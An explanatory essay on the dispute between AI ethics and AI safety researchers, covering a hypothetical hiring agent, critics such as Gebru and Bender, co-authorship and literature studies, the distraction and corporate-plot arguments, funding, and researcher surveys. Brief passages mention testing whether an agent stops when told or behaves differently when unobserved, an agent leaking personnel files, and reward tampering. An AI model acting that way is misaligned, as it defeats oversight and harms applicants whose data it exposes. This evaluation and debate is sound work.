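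She would also test whether the agent admits its mistakes, stops when told to, and behaves the same when it has no sign that anyone is testing it. She would recommend blocking its access to personnel files, requiring a person to approve attachments, logging its actions and installing a cut-off. Stolen bank details aren't a catastrophe, but a power company may also use the same underlying model. If her tests showed that the model could break into well-defended systems, she might ask its developer not to release it until better safeguards existed.

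Each kind of research could miss problems that the other finds. A hiring agent that treats men and women alike may still email personnel files to a thief, and one that resists every attack may still reject good candidates for having had children. The recommendations can also conflict, because a detailed log helps investigators but also holds a lot of applicants' personal data.

Researchers in both fields should be concerned when many institutions rely on the same model. If ten employers use unrelated screening tools, and each tool has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a certain good applicant, the chance that all ten reject her is about one in ten million. If all ten use the same model and it judges her the same way each time, the chance is 20%. A researcher who studies present harms would focus on the applicant shut out of work by a single error, while one who studies catastrophic risk would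 focus on the possibility of many institutions failing at the same moment.

### What harm-focused researchers want built

Proving that the hiring agent is unfair doesn't settle what to do about it. The chain could repair it, buy a simpler program or go back to human recruiters, and a government could ban such agents. Harm-focused researchers disagree about such choices, and about AI development in general.

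Gebru supports small systems built for a specific purpose. In *Timnit Gebru*, an interview for Scientific American, Satyanarayana (2026) asked Gebru what made her optimistic. She named Te Hiku Media, a New Zealand organisation that builds tools for reviving a language on a small budget and runs its own computer cluster instead of renting from Google or Amazon. Computer science attracted her because she enjoyed working out how few resources a task needs. She thinks large companies now do the opposite and imagine they can have all the data and chips in the world.

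Timnit Gebru rejects the attempt to build a machine that can do everything. In a November interview published by Duran (2026), *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, she said, "Magical machine gods don't exist." In a 2024 paper, she and the philosopher Émile Torres urged researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety procedures. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what traffic it has to carry, but nobody can list everything an all-purpose system might have to do.

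This is a good argument against declaring a general-purpose model safe for every use, but a weaker one against using it for a particular task. The supermarket can test the agent on job applications regardless of what else the model can do. Gebru also wants companies to be held responsible for their products under existing laws. According to Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accuses their leaders of marketing "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent while lobbying to regulate themselves.

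Emily Bender objects to the term "AI" itself. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia article, argues that it has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. She separates three things that researchers mean when they want a system to "generalise":

- A program works on new cases of the same kind. One trained on some X-rays can read others.
- One type of algorithm can learn from different sorts of data, though each trained program does a single job. The same method might produce one program for X-rays and another for birdsong.
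- One program learns as flexibly as a person does.

She calls the third aim "far more problematic". In her view, it has led researchers to treat a large dataset or a varied set of tests as proof of general understanding, and has harmed both science and society. She also writes that the systems for protein folding, chess and translation are separate, each built for its own purpose. That is true of many of her examples, but it describes current chatbots poorly, because one model can now translate a letter, write a program and work out the rules of an unfamiliar game.

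Bender also objects to using today's products. In the slides for a February lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (Bender, 2026), she urged humanities scholars to resist calls to use "AI" in their teaching and research. Gebru's praise for Te Hiku is compatible with Bender's advice to academics, but a university that wanted to build its own small language tools would find more encouragement in Gebru's interviews.

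Margaret Mitchell, their co-author on the "stochastic parrots" paper, is most concerned about how much control people hand over to AI. In February 2025, she and three colleagues at Hugging Face published *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They ranked systems by autonomy, from programs that only process text to agents that write and run new code without human limits, and argued that the risk to people rises at each step. They still saw value in agents that leave people some control. As a warning, they cited a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed a large Soviet missile attack and people averted disaster by checking other sources. Mitchell had complained in 2023 about people who ignored active harms, but this example is about a potential catastrophe.

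Raji concentrates on whether products work. In a 2022 paper, "The Fallacy of AI Functionality", she and three colleagues complained that people argue about the ethics of a system without first checking that it does its job. They recommended drawing on consumer protection and product liability law. She has also worked on making general-purpose models safer. She, Kapoor and staff from Google DeepMind, Meta and Hugging Face contributed to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings of a meeting on safety and openly available AI.

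Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist at Trinity College Dublin, questions what AI researchers are trying to achieve. She and her colleagues read 100 influential machine learning papers and recorded the values invoked in them. Generalisation was the second most common value, as Bender notes. Only 15% of the papers explained how the work met a need in society, and 1% discussed possible harm. Birhane's team also audited two public collections of captioned images and found that the rate of hateful content was nearly 12% higher in the larger one. Her findings are a reason to choose data carefully and to doubt that larger datasets are better, but they don't imply that researchers should stop building AI.

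Raji is closest to Narayanan and Kapoor, because all three want reliable products and institutions that can deal with failures. Like LeCun, Gebru and Bender do not believe an AI takeover is imminent, but they oppose his long-term aim of building machines that match people in every domain.

### Do the two communities work together?

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (December 2025), Roytburg and Miller measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025, and kept the 6,442 that contained at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms and that a language model judged relevant. These papers were written by 20,690 people.

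They scored each paper by the proportion of its matching terms that came from the safety list, from 0 for a paper with only ethics terms to 1 for a paper with only safety terms. By this measure, 44.6% of the papers were purely about safety, 45.9% were purely about ethics, and 9.5% were mixed. They scored authors the same way, then drew a network linking people who had written together, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

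Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same community. If two groups of equal size chose partners at random, the figure would be about 50%. They also counted the steps between researchers, where each step joins two people who have written a paper together. Among pairs with one person from each community, 16.9% were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when a computer shuffled the community labels at random.

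The gap is probably real, but the 83.1% figure may exaggerate it. A paper's terms help determine which community its co-authors are assigned to, so two people may get the same label partly because they wrote together. Shuffling the labels doesn't correct for this, because it breaks the link between authors' labels and their papers. It would also help to know the figure for another pair of neighbouring fields, since most scientists write mainly with people who study the same subject.

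Another of their figures makes the divide look less severe. Among the 4,564 people with at least two papers, 51% had used terms from both lists. This could mean that many researchers work in both areas, or only that the two communities share some vocabulary.

Roytburg and Miller also warn that the connections between the two communities depend on a few people. The best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the communities. But the figure was 86.4% with shuffled community labels, so nearly all of this concentration comes from the structure of the network as a whole. A few professors with many co-authors would connect almost any two groups of researchers.

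The conferences also give an incomplete picture of both communities. Harm-focused researchers publish in law and social science journals, and risk-focused researchers often publish on company websites and online forums. Adding those sources could well make the gap look wider.

### What should count as AI safety?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the division is a mistake. They propose that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing and using AI systems. By this definition, the supermarket's discrimination audit belongs to the field as much as a test of whether an AI system helps people make biological weapons. They reject two narrower definitions, one that limits the field to catastrophes caused by future systems and one that treats it as a branch of engineering.

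Researchers who want the definition of AI safety to include present harms argue that these harms and catastrophic risks often have the same cause. A language model can produce both hate speech and instructions for making a bomb because both were in the text it learned from. A definition that covers only the bomb instructions hides this connection. They also argue that the name of a field affects who gets grants and whom politicians consult, so a narrow definition excludes people who know how to prevent other harms. It also allows a company to advertise its commitment to safety while it resists rules about discrimination or privacy.

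They want conferences to publish both kinds of research and AI companies to stop running separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. They expect some readers to worry that work on catastrophe would lose its priority. They say it would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it did the most to reduce harm, though they suspect it wouldn't.

A broader definition of safety brings both kinds of research into the same field but gives funders no way to choose between them. A funder with one grant to give still has to compare a discrimination audit, which will almost certainly help some people, with research that has a small chance of preventing an enormous disaster. A funder who multiplied the size of each harm by its probability might well choose the second, but Narayanan and Kapoor wouldn't trust the probability.

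Some harm-focused researchers may find the definition too narrow. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that it often excludes questions about power, legitimacy and justice because they aren't naturally about reducing harm. Suppose the supermarket's agent became perfectly accurate, and an applicant still objected that no company should let a machine decide who gets work. The definition wouldn't count her objection as AI safety, though Gebru and Bender would probably consider it important.

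For *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed published research on AI safety. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work for papers on AI that mentioned safety, robustness or alignment, and followed references from 11 influential papers. They read the most relevant of the 2,783 results and kept 383.

The papers fell into eight groups by type of risk. The largest group was about noise and outliers, meaning faulty or unusual data that causes a system to make mistakes, as when a smudge on a road sign confuses a self-driving car. Other groups covered deliberate attacks, poor monitoring and robots that do something dangerous while learning. The smallest covered undesirable behaviour, such as a system tampering with its own reward, and included the few papers directly about existential risk.

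Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the ordinary safety engineering used for aircraft and medicines. They see three drawbacks in presenting it as mainly about existential risk. Researchers with other motives may feel excluded, the public may think the field deals with nothing else, and people who doubt the extinction story may resist safety measures in general. They don't want anyone to stop studying existential risk.

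The review shows that "safety" has a broad meaning in academic journals, but it can't show what the risk-focused community works on. The search ended on 1 November 2023 and left out most preprints and the online forums where that community publishes much of its work. Searching for "robust" was also bound to find many papers about noisy data. The review's coverage of present harms is incomplete too, because it excluded papers tied to one very specific use. That rule could easily have excluded an audit of a hiring tool.

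### The strongest objections from each side

Harm-focused researchers can fairly object that events too rarely correct the risk-focused agenda. A supermarket can prove within a week that an auditor miscounted the women who got interviews. But if a risk-focused researcher overestimates the danger of next year's models and no disaster follows, she can say that the safeguards worked or that the danger is still to come. She could answer this objection by predicting results that others can check, such as how often a model will disobey an instruction to stop, and by saying beforehand what would change her mind. But a failed prediction of that kind would be weak evidence about the chance of extinction.

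The objection is also moral. In remarks reposted by Belshaw in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, said that waiting for a danger that threatens even the most privileged people implies that harm to low-paid workers and minorities doesn't matter until then. That is a reason to act on present harms now, though it doesn't show that the larger danger is unreal. Whether concern about catastrophe draws attention or money away from those people is a factual question.

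Risk-focused researchers can reply that a method that starts from documented damage needs someone to be hurt first. "Gender Shades" worked because the companies could correct their programs and Raji could test them again. Nobody could do the same after an irreversible loss of control. Harm-focused researchers can also test systems before release, and Mitchell's paper on autonomous agents warns about damage that had mostly not happened yet. But to do this, they have to rely on the kind of indirect evidence they criticise in research on catastrophic risk.

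Rapid progress strengthens the reply, because an audit that takes a year may describe a model nobody uses any more. Obsolete's *In Defense of "Artificial Intelligence"*, a book excerpt, criticises sceptics for debating what counts as true "thinking" instead of asking what AI can do and how quickly that is changing. This is a fair criticism of Bender's argument about terminology, but it doesn't apply to Raji, who tests what products do.

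Roytburg and Miller also describe the complaint that harm-focused researchers make recommendations too vague for an engineer to carry out. A programmer told to make the hiring agent "just" has to choose between several measures of fairness, which can conflict. The complaint is reasonable when the remedy is a change to the model, but many of the remedies are for managers and lawmakers. For example, the supermarket could let rejected applicants appeal to a person without changing any code.

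## Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms or help AI companies?

Critics of the extinction warnings often complain both that the warnings take attention, money and talent away from present harms and that they serve the companies that issue them. Either complaint could be true without the other. Donors worried about extinction could stop paying for audits of hiring software without OpenAI earning anything, and a company could impress investors with frightening predictions while the money for audits kept growing.

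### The distraction argument

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its editors described narratives about existential risk as fearmongering and "not constructive", in a passage quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, an academic reply. Critics have mostly made this case in editorials and interviews, without setting out each step. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, therefore reconstructed it. Their first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

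1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. It lets technology executives dominate the public discussion of AI policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
3. It leads AI companies to steer public discussion towards future risks.
4. It leads politicians to write laws about future AI instead of today's.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. The conclusion is that talk of existential risk does distract from that harm.

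The first premise is empirical, since all four parts are claims about cause and effect. The second is partly empirical too, even though it looks like a point of logic. It holds only if attention and money spent on one problem become unavailable for the other.

For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation for both the investment and the alarm. Executives are prominent in debates about AI policy, but tobacco and energy executives were also prominent in debates about their industries, and they usually played risks down. As for politicians, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content in 2024 and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic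 risk.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction claims are "largely unsupported", which is more cautious than calling them false. Much of their own evidence consists of single examples. Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. The researchers accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, a developer who worries about bias may spend money on cleaning the training data, which might do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

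Their version also leaves out a simpler kind of distraction, which doesn't involve executives. A reporter, donor or graduate student who spends a year on the risk of human extinction can't spend that year on the harms of hiring software.

### What extinction headlines do to public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three online experiments that two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran in 2024 to directly test one part of the argument. They recruited 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

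One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about present harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

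The table shows how far the extinction headlines moved the average rating. A dash means that the study didn't use that measure.

| What participants rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
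| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

*This result is not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many, a few will look significant by chance.

The headlines made people think AI somewhat more capable of causing an existential disaster. They did not make people think it less capable of causing present harms, and in February they made people think it more capable of doing so. In the June study, participants considered present harms much more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

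The −0.42 is the only result that supports the critics. In May, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, and the result only just missed the usual threshold for significance. In June, with a larger sample, the estimate was slightly positive, so the May result may well have been chance.

Hoes told the University of Zurich's news service that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. The newsletter post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites the experiments as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes's wording fits the evidence better. The participants read a few headlines once and answered soon afterwards, so the experiments did not test the effect of months of front-page stories. They also rated each kind of harm separately, so they could give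 all of them high scores.

People who control budgets can't give more money to one problem without leaving less for others. Suppose a foundation has $10 million to spend on AI, and its directors read a persuasive book about extinction. They might remain just as worried about discrimination as before and still move $4 million to research on loss of control. A parliamentary committee with one free afternoon must also choose which problem to discuss. Finding that warnings of catastrophe don't change public concern about present harms therefore doesn't show whether they affect funding or legislation.

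### News, laws and money

Before the autumn of 2026, extinction did not dominate the news about AI. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), which studied coverage in 27 countries, found that existential risks were a "small but not entirely insignificant part" of that coverage. According to *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), journalists concentrated on tangible effects on society, and misinformation ranked higher in their reports than in research papers.

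Both studies predate Jacob Coxon's resignation, so their findings may not describe news coverage since then. Johnston (2026) reported in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that news organisations covered AI risk heavily in the weeks after he resigned, and that polling by Blue Rose Research suggested the subject had gained more importance for the public in a week than in the previous year.

Legislation is some of the best evidence against the distraction argument, at least in the American states. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 144 state AI laws passed in 2025 and describes two of them as AI safety laws. Those two, in California and New York, apply to developers of the most capable models. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counts another 109 laws passed by July 2026. Chatbots were the most common subject. Engine's *As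 the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) counts close to 100 chatbot bills in 34 states, and at least a dozen of the bills became law. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) describes a general move towards separate bills for "discrete harms" in areas such as health care and employment.

It's hard to argue that lawmakers have focused mainly on catastrophe, though they might have passed more laws about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction. The number of laws is also a poor guide to their strength. Only 28 of the 144 laws from 2025 placed specific duties on private companies that develop or use AI.

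The funding figures look more favourable to the critics. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main charitable funders of AI safety, and its estimates for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion, more than three times the total for 2025. Some of the money is counted twice because funders give to one another. More than half comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which expects to give $1 billion.

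By comparison, ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, have promised $500 million over five years for work on AI's effects on democracy, education, culture, jobs and security (MacArthur Foundation, *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*). That averages $100 million a year, a tenth of what Coefficient Giving alone expects to spend in 2026. Researchers who study present harms also have other sources of money, such as universities and governments, so the gap is smaller than these figures suggest.

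But a funding gap doesn't show that one field took money from the other. To show that, critics would need to know what the donors would otherwise have funded. Coefficient Giving grew out of a partnership with GiveWell, which looks for the most effective charities, and AI safety is only one of about a dozen causes it supports. If its donors stopped fearing an AI catastrophe, they might well spend the money on malaria nets rather than audits. The OpenAI Foundation, which Manifund expects to give $250 million in 2026, is a likelier case of competition, because its purposes include spending on AI's effects. But its programme already covers AI's impact on young people, which is a present harm as well as a future one.

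Competition for talent is harder to measure. Coefficient Giving pays for training, mentoring and career advice, and a computer scientist who takes a job testing models for dangerous abilities isn't available to audit hiring software. But some of the people who take such jobs would otherwise have joined an AI company or a bank, so research on present harms didn't lose them. This part of the distraction argument is plausible, but confirming it would require evidence about which jobs people would otherwise have chosen.

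### Danger as advertising

Critics say warnings of catastrophe could benefit AI companies by serving as advertising, leading to rules that shut out rivals, and leading to bans on open-weight models.

The simplest argument that talk of catastrophe helps AI companies is that it works as advertising. An investor who hears that AI might kill everyone may conclude that it is at least capable of routine business tasks. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that stories about rogue agents and the end of civilisation bring publicity and impress potential investors. Marx, a Canadian technology critic, thinks the companies themselves are the greater threat.

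Gary Marcus makes a similar charge without accusing anyone of lying. He thinks a decade of "Doomer" talk has made the leading companies "wealthier and more powerful", and writes that venture capitalists "toss in billions more" whenever someone predicts that AI will kill everyone. He adds that none of the safety research these people have sponsored has produced a working solution to the core problem.

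Marcus doesn't separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of the products. ChatGPT's release gave investors an obvious reason to back OpenAI, whatever its executives said about extinction. Nvidia has become the world's most valuable company under a chief executive who dismisses the warnings.

The early history of OpenAI and Anthropic supports Marcus's argument better than their recent fundraising does. Fear of AI helped to create both companies, even if it has not brought them paying customers. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when it was still a non-profit, and Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's founders, joined OpenAI's board. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who has given away tens of millions of dollars to reduce existential risk, led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021.

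LeCun's charges against Amodei are more personal. In the interview with Forlini, he attacked effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long been concerned about AI. He called it "super toxic" and said its followers inside AI companies suffer from a "paranoia" that leads them to make bad decisions. He also said Amodei tries to distance himself from Open Philanthropy but is "totally into it", and pointed out that Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Karnofsky. Amodei denies being an effective altruist.

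These accusations conflict with the claim that the warnings are advertising, because someone who is deluded about a danger isn't inventing it to sell a product. LeCun even called the warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", since they terrify the public and damage the industry. If he is right, the companies are hurting their own business by issuing them. Marx could reply that investors react differently from the public, but would need evidence about investors.

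### Rules that shut out rivals

Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. A large company can benefit from a strict rule if the rule hurts its competitors more. Suppose a government requires every AI developer to pay for a $5 million safety audit every year. The audit would take 0.025% of the revenue of a company that brings in $20 billion a year, but half the revenue of a start-up that brings in $10 million.

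OpenAI's behaviour in Illinois partly fits this theory. The company endorsed a state bill that requires outside audits from 2028, although it had opposed similar bills before, as Engine reported. It described the result as a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set a standard for the whole market. But if OpenAI wanted such rules to keep rivals out, it is odd that it fought the earlier ones. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. The law California passed the following year applies its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it puts little burden on start-ups.

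A company may resist regulation until it looks inevitable and then try to shape it. That is a reason to check who would have to comply with each bill and what it would cost them, but it doesn't show that the company invented the danger.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, suspects a different motive. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that he put the chance of the world ending in 2030 at 0% and accused those who warn of it of wanting to be "relieved of the laws we do have". Relief from existing laws would help a company in nearly the opposite way from strict new laws. A company might want both, but critics who allege a plot should say which one it is meant to achieve.

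### Bans on open-weight models

In October 2023, LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on X of lobbying that would end with a few companies in control of AI. He worked at the time for Meta, which released open-weight models that competed with those of companies that charge for access. *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, similarly complained that fear of superintelligence was making AI "less transparent and more consolidated".

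A law could have this effect without mentioning open models. For example, a government might require developers to be able to withdraw any model that turns out to be dangerous. OpenAI could comply by shutting down the model on its servers, but a developer who has let a million people download a model can't get the copies back. The rule might be justified, but companies that sell closed models would still gain from it.

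This version depends least on bad faith of the three, but the state laws passed so far offer it little support. California's and New York's safety laws require developers to write and share safety reports, and neither bans open-weight models. The critics are mostly concerned about laws that governments might pass later.

### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, who also wrote the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, calls the stories about hype, distraction and regulatory capture "clearly false" in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He gives three reasons.

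The first is that many people who warn about AI don't work for AI companies. He cites a survey of AI researchers, most of them academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. He also points to Bengio and to Hinton, who left Google in 2023 and has since spent his time warning about AI. Others have risked losing money to speak. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he could have lost about $2 million in shares.

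Alexander's second reason is that the leaders were worried before they had companies to promote. In October 2013, Amodei took part in a long discussion with Yudkowsky and others about how to deal with the danger of superintelligence. He didn't work in the technology industry then, and Anthropic was founded more than seven years later. By 2017 he was working on safety at OpenAI and told an interviewer that he wanted competing laboratories to cooperate so that they wouldn't neglect safety. Page Hedley, whom Amodei hired that year as an adviser, proposed a coalition of laboratories to avoid an arms race. Hedley later recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

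In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In 2023, when ChatGPT was a huge success, he said he didn't think humanity would go extinct. If talk of extinction had been good advertising, he would have had little reason to play it down then.

Alexander's third reason is that plots like these would be "incredibly dumb". LeCun's remark about the worst marketing campaign supports this if the goal is advertising, but companies could still profit from a rule that shut out their rivals.

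The leaders' early record is convincing evidence that the warnings did not begin as a sales pitch. It does not rebut Marcus's complaint, which is about the warnings' effects. A company can get richer from a sincere prediction, or from its leaders' sincere belief that dangerous technology is safest under their own control.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, presses this last point in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He takes the fear of catastrophe seriously, but objects to a plan that Alexander wants to keep as an option, in which safety-minded companies build powerful AI as fast as they can and then use their lead over less careful rivals to make it safer. Buterin argues that in practice this is the same as an openly nationalistic race for dominance, because both rest on the belief that the good side must build powerful AI first. The more the people at a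 company fear catastrophe, the more powerful the plan makes the company, even if they are all honest.

### Who gains from saying what?

If a financial interest is a reason to distrust people who warn about AI, it is also a reason to distrust many of those who don't.

| Person or organisation | Position | Financial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Sam Altman | Catastrophe is a serious risk | They run companies that sell AI, and could gain or lose from regulation |
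| Jensen Huang | Predictions of doom are irresponsible | Nvidia sells the chips that a slowdown would make less valuable |
| Yann LeCun | He has "zero concerns" about extinction | His company, AMI Labs, is worth more than €3 billion and needs investors to doubt language models |
| Yoshua Bengio | Catastrophe is a serious risk | His non-profit, LawZero, depends on donors who fund AI safety |
| Timnit Gebru | Talk of extinction hides present harms | Her institute depends on grants, and Ford and MacArthur helped to launch it |
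| Coefficient Giving | Catastrophe is a serious risk | By default it keeps no stake in AI companies it invests in, and gives the shares to a malaria charity |
| OpenAI Foundation | It funds work on AI safety and resilience | It owns a large part of OpenAI |

LeCun opposes a slowdown, even though one that applied only to the largest language models could help AMI Labs, which is building something else. Alexander has a small financial interest too. Manifund lists him among the evaluators for Lightcone Commons, a new fund for AI safety projects, and the evaluators share a fee of up to 2% on the grants.

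Johnston collected more than 10,000 posts on X to see who was attacking safety advocates after Coxon's resignation. Many of the busiest accounts belonged to people or groups with ties to the AI industry, the White House or political organisations that oppose regulation. One was the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which helps fund some of the campaigning against regulation. Johnston concedes that AI safety groups are also well funded, and he found prominent critics with no known links to the industry. His work shows who joined in more clearly than whether anyone organised the attacks, because he searched for accounts that were pushing this message and such a big story would have provoked a reaction anyway.

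These interests affect how much a reader should learn from the fact that someone has issued a warning or reassurance, not whether AI is dangerous. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real, and an expert then warns about it. If the expert would warn 80% of the time when the danger was real and 20% of the time when it wasn't, the reader's estimate should rise to about 31%. If the expert is paid to warn and would do so 80% of the time in either case, the estimate should stay at 10%. It shouldn't fall, because an uninformative warning is not evidence of safety. By the same reasoning, Huang's reassurances are not evidence of danger.

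Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, agrees that the warnings are more than marketing, but doesn't think their sincerity is a reason for anyone else to believe them. He says nearly everyone in AI safety belongs to the Rationalist community, a movement that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing on how to reason well. If so, agreement among 20 of them is weaker evidence than if each had reached the view independently. His objection applies less to Hinton and Bengio, who became alarmed late in their careers, after decades of building the technology outside that movement.

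## How many AI researchers share these views?

Journalists quote the same few dozen people in this dispute, but many thousands of others publish research on AI. Several teams have surveyed these researchers, and the results look contradictory. In one 2024 survey, 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. In another that year, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparably bad.

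### The University College London survey

The 3% comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey by a team at University College London. The team collected 43,325 AI papers from an online archive, picked 99,516 of their authors at random and emailed them in June and July 2024. They received usable responses from 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those emailed. The paper gives a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. Of the usable responses, 77% came from people at universities or research organisations.

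The team found that 87% of the researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. Among the British public, the figures in an official 2023 survey were 57% and 28%. Only a small majority of the researchers, 54%, saw more benefits than risks, while another 33% saw them as roughly equal (Tech Brew, 2025). Fewer than 1% of the researchers said AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public.

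The team also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and 3,718 people wrote an answer. The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, with some answers in two or three. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Hype, at 5.1%, ranked above existential risk, which 3.4% of people (about 126) named.

The 3.4% for existential risk depends partly on how the team drew its categories. It counted separately the people who wrote about alignment and control (4.0%), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%), AI being unsafe in some unspecified way (1.6%) and the loss of human agency or meaning (1.0%). With existential risk, these add up to 12%, more than the share who wrote about malicious use. That total is on the high side, because some answers fell into more than one category and a person who worries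 about alignment may be thinking of today's chatbots. But it probably also leaves out some people who fear catastrophe, such as those who worry that terrorists will use AI to make a virus, because their answers would have been counted under malicious use. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, presents the 3% as a corrective to media hype in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, but accepts that it "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI.

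People's worries varied with their expectations about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term the team left undefined. About half (51%) agreed that AGI was inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Of those who agreed, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Hype was the main worry for 2% of those who agreed and 10% of those who disagreed. This makes sense because people who doubt that AGI will arrive have little reason to fear it and good reason to consider talk of it hype.

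About 95% of the people who thought AGI inevitable still named some other worry. As a group, they were more likely than other researchers to want AI developed as quickly as possible. LeCun, who also expects human-level AI and doesn't fear it, is less unusual than he may seem.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. Their results support part of this, since nearly a quarter of the answers were about people using AI badly, carelessly or too much. But a researcher can worry about how people use AI without expecting it to spread slowly or stay under human control.

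### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, invites people who have published in leading AI conferences and journals to give forecasts. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists four survey rounds, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024.

In 2023, AI Impacts asked some respondents how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% among the 1,321 people who answered this version of the question. The mean was much higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high probabilities. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, depending on which version of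 the question AI Impacts asked them.

"Disempowerment" includes futures in which AI takes control but everyone survives, so a respondent who finds extinction as implausible as Marcus does could still give a high estimate.

Grace and colleagues found that 68% of the AI researchers they surveyed thought AI that outperforms humans at every task was more likely to turn out well than badly. But 48% of this group put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 5% or more.

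AI Impacts released its 2024 survey results in September 2026. Alexander reports that 72% of respondents wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. In his reply to the critics, he noted that over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. The increase since 2023 may be small, because 51% had already given such an answer to one version of the 2023 question.

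### How one researcher can count in both headlines

A hypothetical researcher trains software to find tumours in X-rays and expects AI to do far more good than harm. When the UCL team asks for her greatest worry, she names criminals using AI to attack hospitals like the one she works with. When AI Impacts asks for the chance that AI causes human extinction or disempowerment, she hesitates and answers 10%. She also thinks safety research deserves more priority.

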